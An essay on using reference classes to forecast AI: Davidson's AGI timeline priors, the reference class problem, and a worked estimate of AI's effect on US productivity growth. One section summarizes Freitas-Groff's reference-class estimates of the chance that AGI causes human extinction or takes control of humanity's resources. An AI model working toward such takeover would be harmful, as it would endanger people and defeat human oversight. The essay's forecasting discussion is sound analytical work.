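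The events of 2026 undermined this rate even though its reference class was well chosen. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an influential assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). On December 2, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.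 The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras covers it in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

If each problem has a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, a list of 100 famous open problems should see one solved about every twenty months. Even a list of 1,000 should see only one solved every two months. These four were solved in about twelve weeks, and it would be hard to name 1,000 problems as famous as these.

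However, the four problems are also a winners-only class, because all of them were solved. P versus NP was still open on December 3, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (December 2026), and so are many less famous problems. The new rate could be ten or a hundred times the old one, and we can't tell which from a list of solved problems. Estimating it would require taking all of AI Impacts' conjectures that were still open at the start of 2026 and counting how many have been resolved since.

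But the proofs do show that the old rate no longer applies. It measured how fast human mathematicians settled conjectures, and AI agents now do part of that work. A better inclusion rule can't fix this, because every case in the class dates from before the change. A rate per calendar year also ignores how many hours of work agents or mathematicians do in that year. For the Navier–Stokes result, ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours each, which adds up to 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years, in less than four days. An hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a mathematician's.

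Davidson had anticipated part of this problem. In a second version of his model, a trial is a 1% increase in the total time researchers have ever spent on AI, rather than a year. He assumed a typical field grows by 4.3% a year and AI research by 11%. Each year of AI research then counts as about two and a half ordinary years, so the sixteen years to 2036 become about 40, and the 64 failed years become about 159. With N at 300, the formula gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%, about double the calendar-year figure.

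A third version counts 1% increases in the computing power behind the largest AI system, and gives about 15%. He started with equal weight on the three versions and a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, which led to his overall figures of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Counting effort is better than counting years because it would include the work of many AI agents doing research, provided that somebody could decide how many human researchers each agent is worth.

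### Objections and replies

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated guide to Davidson's model, warns that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions. Davidson doesn't dispute this. He calls all his arguments for the first-trial probability fairly weak, thinks others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction, and provides a tool for readers to enter their own numbers. But he argues that several weak arguments from different classes can together narrow the range.

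That is true if the errors point in different directions, but if one person chose all the classes while thinking mainly of successes, the errors would add up instead of canceling. The conjectures are some reassurance, since another group compiled them and their 1/170 falls within his range.

He also argues against very high first-trial probabilities in a way that doesn't depend on the reference classes. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 had put the chance that AGI is impossible at 20%. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raise that chance only to 23%. If it is 1/10, they raise it to 67%, because AGI should almost certainly have arrived by then if it were possible. A first-trial probability of 1/10 therefore gives a forecast for 2036 of 5.9%, lower than the 6.3% that results from 1/100.

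Another objection is that the method may count past failure twice. Davidson chose the first-trial probability in 2021, when he knew that 64 years of research had not produced AGI. If that knowledge made him choose a lower probability, the formula lowered the forecast again for the same 64 years. He accepts that this may have happened and that it would make his range too conservative.

The error is small at his central estimate. In the worst case, his 1/300 already includes the full effect of the failures, and he would have chosen 1/236 without them. The forecast should then be 16/(235 + 64 + 16), or 5.1%, instead of 4.2%. His correction for missing failures changed the forecast far more.

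A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the guide, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, makes a more basic complaint that research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the resulting estimate "useless". Davidson agrees that AI research is not literally a series of yearly coin tosses. He treats the model as a convenient way to describe a belief about how long AGI will take, such as "a 25% chance within a century".

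To check whether the coin tosses distort the result, he also tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. With the chance for the first century kept at about 25%, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because success becomes less likely in the earliest years and more of the chance falls later. These changes are modest compared with the effect of choosing another reference class, so his reply seems adequate, though the commenter is right that nobody could observe a first-trial probability directly.

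### Reference classes for catastrophe

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff applied reference classes to what might happen after AGI arrives. His estimates of the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes he uses and how he combines them. His estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AGI would control range from 5% to 60%.

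Much of the spread comes from comparing AGI with very different things. For proposed causes of human extinction such as asteroids, supernovas and bioterrorism, the average chance over fifty years is about 0.005%. For species that had to live alongside a newly intelligent one, the average share driven to extinction is 6.7%. The second class relies heavily on humans, so Freitas-Groff includes some estimates that adjust for how exceptional humans are. Like Davidson, he has to correct for an outstanding success without a good record of the other cases.

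The result also depends on the averaging method. The 6.7% is an ordinary weighted average. A geometric mean of the same estimates is 0.5%, because it averages on a logarithmic scale and so gives tiny estimates more influence.

Past inventions that seemed threatening are perhaps the most natural class for AGI. None of them has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a variant of Laplace's rule that starts with half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. After n inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). Seven inventions give about 6% and eighty give about 0.6%, which are close to the ends of the range he reports for this class. The answer depends mostly on whether one counts broad categories of invention or individual inventions. Survivorship bias is also unavoidable here, as it was with past warnings of extinction.

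He also estimates how often major or potentially transformative inventions transformed society, and gets figures from about 1% to 18%. This is closer to the count missing from Davidson's list of eleven successes, since it includes inventions that disappointed. But he used his own judgment to decide which inventions would have looked transformative in advance, and he already knew how they had turned out.

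Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other with its favorite class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. People who worry most about AI, for example, should find that they are relying on what humans did to other animals. That is a good way to locate a disagreement, but the top of the range is more than 1,600 times the bottom, which is too wide to be much of a forecast. The range supports little more than his own modest conclusions, that the risk deserves attention and that most of the classes don't put it above 50%.

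### Where these forecasts stand in 2026

Forecasters took reference classes for AGI more seriously a few years ago than they do now. In a January 2023 review, Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted various models of when AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive. Davidson's was the best-rated outside-view model, with a weight of 0.28. The favorite, with 0.50, was an inside-view model by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing power AGI needs by comparison with brains and evolution. The median date was 2052 in Cotra's model and after 2100 in Davidson's. The staff disagreed widely about Davidson's model, with one giving it half of the total weight and another giving it 8%.

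The review also noted that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records, had recently moved its forecast much earlier. This seemed to be in large part because the team had shifted from outside-view to inside-view models.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, survey the field for the research organization RAND. They argue that historical analogies are "of limited value" because AGI is unprecedented. Their main chapter on methods covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. Davidson's model appears only in an appendix, where they report that its central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of this century. That is hard to reconcile with his own estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100.

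The methods that replaced reference classes also have selection problems. Sarma and colleagues point out that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists, presumably because people who doubt that a field will succeed tend not to join it. Low response rates could make this worse. Only 17% of the researchers contacted for the 2022 survey that Epoch AI reviewed responded. The median forecast in the next survey was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in 2022, and by early 2026 the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 2033. No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, so nobody can judge from results which method deserves more trust. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which the RAND survey cites, found that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' predictions or from past predictions that had failed.

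Davidson's model has also held up poorly since 2020 for a reason unrelated to selection. In its simplest form, it counts each year without AGI as a failure and ignores any progress made that year. If AGI has still not arrived at the end of 2026, n rises to 70 and h falls to 10, so with N at 300 the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%. The estimate drops even though AI went from writing passable paragraphs to settling famous problems in mathematics during those six years.

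Davidson deliberately left out evidence about AI's abilities and offered his result as a starting point for forecasters who had such evidence to adjust. In 2021 a forecaster might have made only a small adjustment. The evidence he left out is now much stronger than the eleven successes he used, and a forecaster who stopped at 2.6% would be ignoring most of what we know about AI. Sarma and colleagues still see the model as a useful check on inside-view forecasts, which may all share the same mistakes. It would be a better check if somebody collected the record of failed research goals that Davidson asked for.

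## How should a forecaster choose among several defensible reference classes?

With the record of failed research goals that Davidson asked for, forecasters would know how often such goals succeed. They would still have to decide whether to compare AI with research goals, consumer products, investment booms or something else. Each of these classes could give a different base rate, even if it included all its failures.

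The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. In one of his invented examples, living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Whether John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, should go there seems to depend on which class he is placed in.

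We can't work out Smith's chance of benefiting from these two rates, even if both are exactly right. Suppose that 1,000 English people and 1,000 consumptives have gone to Madeira, and that fifty people belong to both groups. All fifty could be among the 100 English people who benefited, or all fifty could be among the 100 consumptives who suffered, so the success rate for people like Smith could be anything from 0% to 100%. The only way to find out is to trace those fifty. For AI, that would mean tracing earlier technologies that resembled it in every way that matters, and there don't seem to be any.

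Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects most useful accounts of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency. He thinks part of it disappears if we treat every probability as relative to a class, so that "AI's chance of success" is incomplete until we name the class. But he concedes that this leaves open which probability to act on.

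*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who predicts many cases at once, though they can't solve it for an individual case. For example, a bank with a million loans can check which way of grouping borrowers best predicted defaults. AI is a single case, so a forecaster can at most check whether a way of choosing classes would have worked for earlier technologies.

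### Narrow classes and broad ones

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Narrowing a class makes its cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster (someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments), gives the example of predicting how long Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men his age are a large class, but the others don't run a country. A much closer match is the class of dictators of small nuclear powers who know how Gaddafi died after giving up his nuclear program, but Kim is its only member.

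A rough formula shows how much relevance a forecaster should give up for more cases:

typical error = √(p × (1 − p) / n + m²)

Here p is the class's success rate, n is the number of cases, and m is the mismatch, the gap between the class's true rate and the true chance for the case being forecast. Suppose AI's true chance of some outcome is 30%. Five cases with no mismatch still give a typical error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 5), or about 20 percentage points, because the sample is so small. A class of 100 cases whose true rate is 40% has a mismatch of 10 points and a typical error of about 11. The two classes would do equally well if the larger one's mismatch were about 20 points.

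This favors broader classes than most people would choose, but nobody knows in advance how much a class differs from the case being forecast. As a compromise, a forecaster can start with the broad class's rate and adjust it using the narrow class. If the broad rate is 20% and the forecaster gives it the weight of ten close cases, then three successes in five close cases give (2 + 3) / (10 + 5), or 33%. The weight of ten is a judgment about how relevant the broad class is, and it is better to state it.

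Narrow classes are also easier to manipulate, because every extra condition is a chance to exclude an inconvenient case.

### Reference class tennis

The complaint about reference class tennis, which Freitas-Groff had to answer, goes back at least to October 2005. That month, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a mailing list about whether AI had a reference class. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) said that no past situation was similar enough, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be.

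Hanson (2005), replying under the same title, suggested using the class of events that someone predicted while saying that nothing like them had ever happened. A forecaster could count how many of these events occurred and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what the data would show when he chose the class. He asked why Hanson hadn't instead used predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson accepted that leaving out data because of its effect on the result can cause bias, but he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually be a big improvement.

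Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, which uses the name "reference class tennis" and compares three classes for AI that can improve itself:

| Who proposed it | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| taw, a forum contributor | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing much happens, since by taw's count none came true |
| Hanson | Jumps in growth: animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The economy doubles every week or two |
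| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, and the start of human design | A change so large that extrapolation fails |

Whichever forecast came true, its supporters could say afterward that AI had obviously belonged in their reference class. Yudkowsky applies this criticism to his own class too, and says he would rather reason about causes, even if that gives only weak and vague predictions.

He does accept the outside view for homework. Students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished one day before the deadline, just as they had with earlier essays. He thinks a reference class is reliable when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another, and when similar forces are at work in all of them. Both conditions are necessary. Animal brains and farming differ so much from each other that almost any new case would meet the first condition.

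In the comments, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion. He described the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, and suggested comparing how reliable each side's abstractions had been in the past. That seems right, but the comparison would require a record of past predictions, which neither side had.

Yudkowsky is right to warn against choosing classes after the fact, which can cause large errors even if every class is reasonable. Suppose a forecaster estimates base rates from five classes, each of which is right on average but has a typical error of 10 points. If the errors are independent and the forecaster reports only the highest rate, it will be about 12 points too high on average. The forecaster can avoid this by choosing the class before seeing its base rate, or by reporting all five rates.

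Better explanations can also settle these disputes. *The Outside View isn't magic* gives the example of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Schools that get money for higher test scores find ways to raise scores without teaching better. Someone who understands why this happens doesn't need to argue about whether schools belong in a class with Soviet factories. They can also see why it doesn't happen with GDP, since no shoe factory would falsify its sales to influence interest rates.

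Nobody has a complete explanation of how technologies raise growth, but a partial one can still help a forecaster choose a reference class. For example, if the gains from electricity came late because firms had to reorganize, a forecaster should compare AI with technologies that required similar reorganization.

In a 2023 interview, Kahneman advised using several reference classes. If their statistics agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. This is good advice provided the classes don't share a defect. Three lists of famous inventions, for example, will agree because all three leave out the failures.

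### A procedure

These steps combine the lessons from funds, large projects and failed technologies:

1. Write down the question, including the measure, the deadline and the source that will settle it. Otherwise almost any result can count as a success.
2. Write an inclusion rule that uses only facts people could have known at the time. "Inventions that transformed the economy" fails this test, while "inventions that a tenth of firms had bought" passes.
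3. Take the cases from dated lists, such as old trade directories, because memory supplies mostly winners.
4. Follow every case, including those that merged into something else, as Elton and colleagues did with funds.
5. Count unfinished cases separately, to avoid the errors that censoring causes.
6. Narrow the class to cases that passed the tests AI has passed, and apply each test to the failures as well as the winners.
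7. Repeat the exercise with rival classes and report every result. The spread shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of class.
8. Adjust the result for direct evidence about AI, and say by how much. Doing this last lets readers who disagree about the evidence keep the historical part.

For the last step, it helps to decide in advance what would change the forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest setting triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own.

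Nobody can follow the procedure perfectly, because everyone who chooses a class for AI already knows what happened to electricity and the internet. A written rule at least lets someone else add the cases the forecaster forgot.

### Will AI raise productivity growth by a full point?

Suppose the question is whether AI will add one percentage point to annual growth in American output per hour over the next ten years. That would leave output per hour about 10% higher than it would otherwise be.

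#### Fixing the question

Nobody can observe how fast productivity would have grown without AI, so the forecaster needs a measurable substitute. One option is to ask whether output per hour will grow at least one percentage point a year faster from the third quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2036 than it did over the previous ten years. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since the end of 2019. If in the three years before that it grew 1.5% a year, the average for the previous business cycle, then the ten-year average is about 2.0%, and growth would have to reach about 3.0% a year.

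The target would be 2.5% if the forecaster started instead from the previous cycle's 1.5%, and 3.2% if they started from the average of 2.2% since 1947. The computer boom, at roughly 3% a year, would have met only the lower target.

The choice of measure matters as well. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour grew by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. An optimist and a skeptic could each support their view with a figure from the same press release. The natural measure to fix in advance is the usual headline one, which covers all businesses except farms and grew by 2.4%.

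The forecaster should also specify which version of the data will settle the question. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figures for hours worked, which helped raise its estimate of growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. A revision of that size could turn a narrow miss in 2036 into a success.

Even then, the substitute isn't perfect. Growth could speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI could add a full point to growth while something else, such as an aging workforce, subtracts one.

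#### Three classes

A reference class of American decades avoids selecting on past winners because it includes every decade. Counting back from 2026 gives seven decades and six changes from one decade to the next. Only one change, the rise to the 1996–2006 decade of the computer boom, was clearly a full point, so the base rate is one in six, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 56%, and shifting the cutoff dates by a few years could change the count. The class is also only weakly relevant, since most of these decades didn't begin with a technology like AI.

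Promoted technologies are a more relevant reference class. Mullany counted more than 200 on Gartner's charts by 2016, all of which appeared at least ten years ago. At most one could have raised economy-wide growth by a full percentage point over a decade, because only one such rise occurred. Even if we credit that rise entirely to the internet, though computers and chips also contributed, the base rate is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%.

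But few of those technologies got as far as AI has. Suppose we count only those that reached a billion users. Smartphones and social networks did so without causing a productivity boom. Nobody seems to have counted the others. If seven of the 200 reached a billion users and only the internet caused a boom, the base rate is 14%. It would be 25% if four had reached that mark and 10% if ten had. A technology that took several decades to raise growth wouldn't count as a success here, because the question gives AI only until 2036.

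The class may also understate AI's prospects, because "AI" covers a family of technologies while many of Gartner's entries are much narrower.

General-purpose technologies are the closest match to AI and the smallest class. Suppose the class contains steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine, and computers together with the internet. A technology qualifies if growth rose by a full percentage point in the decade after it had spread about as far as AI has today. Computers probably qualify, and electricity might. Steam doesn't, by Crafts's account, and the engine is unclear. Counting electricity but not the engine gives two in four, or 50%. All four technologies eventually succeeded, so this estimate is best treated as assuming that AI will too.

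| Class | Cases | Rises of a full point | Base rate | Main judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American decades | 6 | 1 | 17% | Where each decade starts |
| Promoted technologies with a billion users | About 7 | 1 | 14% | How many passed, and who gets credit for the boom |
| General-purpose technologies at AI's stage | 4 | 2 | 50% | When each reached that stage, and what followed |

Weighting the three classes equally gives 27%. Leaving out the winners-only class gives about 16%, and using it alone gives 50%, so the class with the most selection differs most from the others.

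The 17% and 14% base rates are less reassuring than they look, because the same computer boom is the only success in each class. It is also one of the two successes among general-purpose technologies, so all three base rates would be lower if the boom had been slightly weaker. Equal weights are also a judgment, and someone who thinks general-purpose technologies are by far the best comparison could reasonably give them more weight.

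#### Adding direct evidence

To update the forecast, the forecaster estimates how much more likely each piece of evidence would be if AI were going to raise growth by a full point than if it weren't, then multiplies the odds by that factor. A 27% chance means odds of 27 to 73, or 0.37.

A forecaster should give the productivity figures a factor of about 1, because gains from earlier technologies also came late. The strong third quarter of 2026 doesn't change this, since productivity grew at an annualized rate of only 0.3% in the first quarter (Quartz, 2026).

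Evidence from software is more informative because programmers have taken up AI quickly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match, and most of the gain never reached users. This may be because someone still had to review the code and decide what was worth building, or because much of the extra code wasn't needed.

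This is a reason not to treat faster work on a task as an equal gain in output, but it doesn't rule out a full point. If AI raised the value of output per hour by 30% across a third of the economy, the total gain would be about 10%, which is just enough. But extra releases that nobody downloads add little value, and other industries may gain less than software, so a factor of 0.7 seems reasonable.

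AI's rapid progress is evidence in the other direction. Systems that can settle famous mathematical problems may be able to do far more kinds of work by 2036, and no ordinary consumer product improved like this. The forecaster might give this evidence a factor of 2. The number of AI users shouldn't count again, because it has already served as the test for promoted technologies.

The factors multiply to 1 × 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which raises the odds from 0.37 to 0.52 and the chance from 27% to 34%. A forecaster who starts from the promoted technologies would go from 14% to 19%, and one who starts from the general-purpose technologies would go from 50% to 58%.

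These factors are guesses, and the one for rapid progress matters most. A forecaster who thinks AI will soon do most office work might use 5 instead of 2, which gives 56% from the same starting point of 27%. So a skeptic and an enthusiast could agree on every historical case and still land on opposite sides of 50%. The procedure can't settle that disagreement, but it shows them they should argue about what AI will be able to do, not about whether it resembles electricity.

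### Is AI too new to have a reference class?

Many people think no earlier technology is similar enough to AI for a useful comparison. Earlier machines replaced muscle or did fixed calculations, while AI can reason, write programs and take part in research. By Yudkowsky's test, AI may differ from electricity and the internet more than those two differ from each other.

This objection is too broad if it applies to every forecast about AI. The telephone and the airplane were also unprecedented when they appeared, but both had to attract customers and investors. A technology's novelty is little reason to discard the historical record when forecasting adoption, project costs or share prices, because these depend in large part on how people and organizations behave.

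People also make similar forecasting errors across different subjects. *The Outside View isn't magic* rejects outside-view arguments from grand historical trends but defends those based on human error, because people who were overconfident about past inventions are probably overconfident about AI too. Such overconfidence is a reason to widen a forecast's range, but not always to lower the forecast.

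Skeptics should be careful about citing the common claim that experts have repeatedly promised human-level AI and been wrong. Karnofsky, drawing on a review of past AI forecasts, reports that excitement about human-level AI was concentrated between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial "expert systems" for narrow tasks. The class of failed waves of enthusiasm for human-level AI may therefore have only one member, which is too few for a base rate.

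The objection is much stronger for questions about AGI, explosive growth or human extinction. If AI systems could do all the research needed to improve AI, they might create a feedback loop that electricity never had. A forecaster can't estimate how often such loops lead to explosive growth from a reference class that contains none.

For these questions, almost any starting point is open to dispute. Karnofsky considers the argument that this century is unlikely to be the most important in history simply because there are so many others. Counting past and future centuries gives a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. After considering what is unusual about the present, Karnofsky puts it at 15% to 30%. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the arguments about the present, so checking those is more useful than checking the count of centuries.

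Hanson's class of supposedly unprecedented events could still be useful. If somebody had collected a few hundred predictions of such events and 2% had come true, anyone making another would need strong evidence for it. The proposal is more than twenty years old and unfortunately still lacks a good dataset.

### Does direct evidence make history irrelevant?

Another objection is that even if AI has a reference class, such as the adoption of electric motors, we don't need to study it because we can measure what AI does now.

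For questions about the present, direct evidence is better than a reference class. A survey is a far better way to find out how many employees use AI than any analogy. To find out whether AI can settle a famous open problem in mathematics, we can look at the problems it has settled.

Direct evidence generally outweighs a base rate when that evidence would be very surprising if the forecast were false. Suppose the historical chance of some achievement within two years is 10%. Evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the achievement is coming as if it isn't raises the chance only to 18%. Evidence that is fifty times as likely raises it to 85%. A working prototype may be evidence that strong, but an impressive demonstration often isn't.

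Tests of AI's abilities can also mislead. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, often reach their ceiling within two years of the benchmark's release. Test questions can also get into a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Both problems make it harder to measure how much progress there has been, but neither means that the progress is unreal.

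The economy's use of AI also lags behind what AI can do. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by ten or fifteen years, which explains only a small part of the 69-year gap. Many of the researchers seem to expect a very long delay between when a machine can do a job and when it actually does it. The software study found a much smaller gap of the same kind.

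Even excellent technical knowledge doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Clock speeds rose with each generation of chips for decades, until progress stalled around 2004. A commenter on *Model Combination and Adjustment* describes what the industry knew beforehand. Engineers had described one of the physical causes, current leaking through very small transistors, in 1974. In a 2001 roadmap, the industry warned that chip makers could hit a "Red Brick Wall" as early as 2003. But its roadmaps from 2001 to 2005 still listed future speeds that proved far too high, and it didn't correct them sharply until 2007. The commenter notes that the figures were officially targets, not predictions, which may excuse some of the error.

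Chip experts understood the obstacle well, but they didn't know whether somebody would find a way around it. AI experts are probably in a similar position on the economy. They can see that AI is improving and that firms are slow to reorganize, but they can't tell which will matter more by 2036.

The objection is therefore strongest for AI's abilities now and over the next year or two, and for questions about how many people use it. It is much weaker for productivity over ten years, because most of the relevant evidence doesn't exist yet, though that will change as the decade goes on. If productivity has grown by 2.3% a year by late 2030, it will have to grow by about 3.5% a year for the remaining six years to average 3.0% over the decade. A forecaster could then say a good deal about the answer without comparing AI to earlier technologies such as the steam engine.
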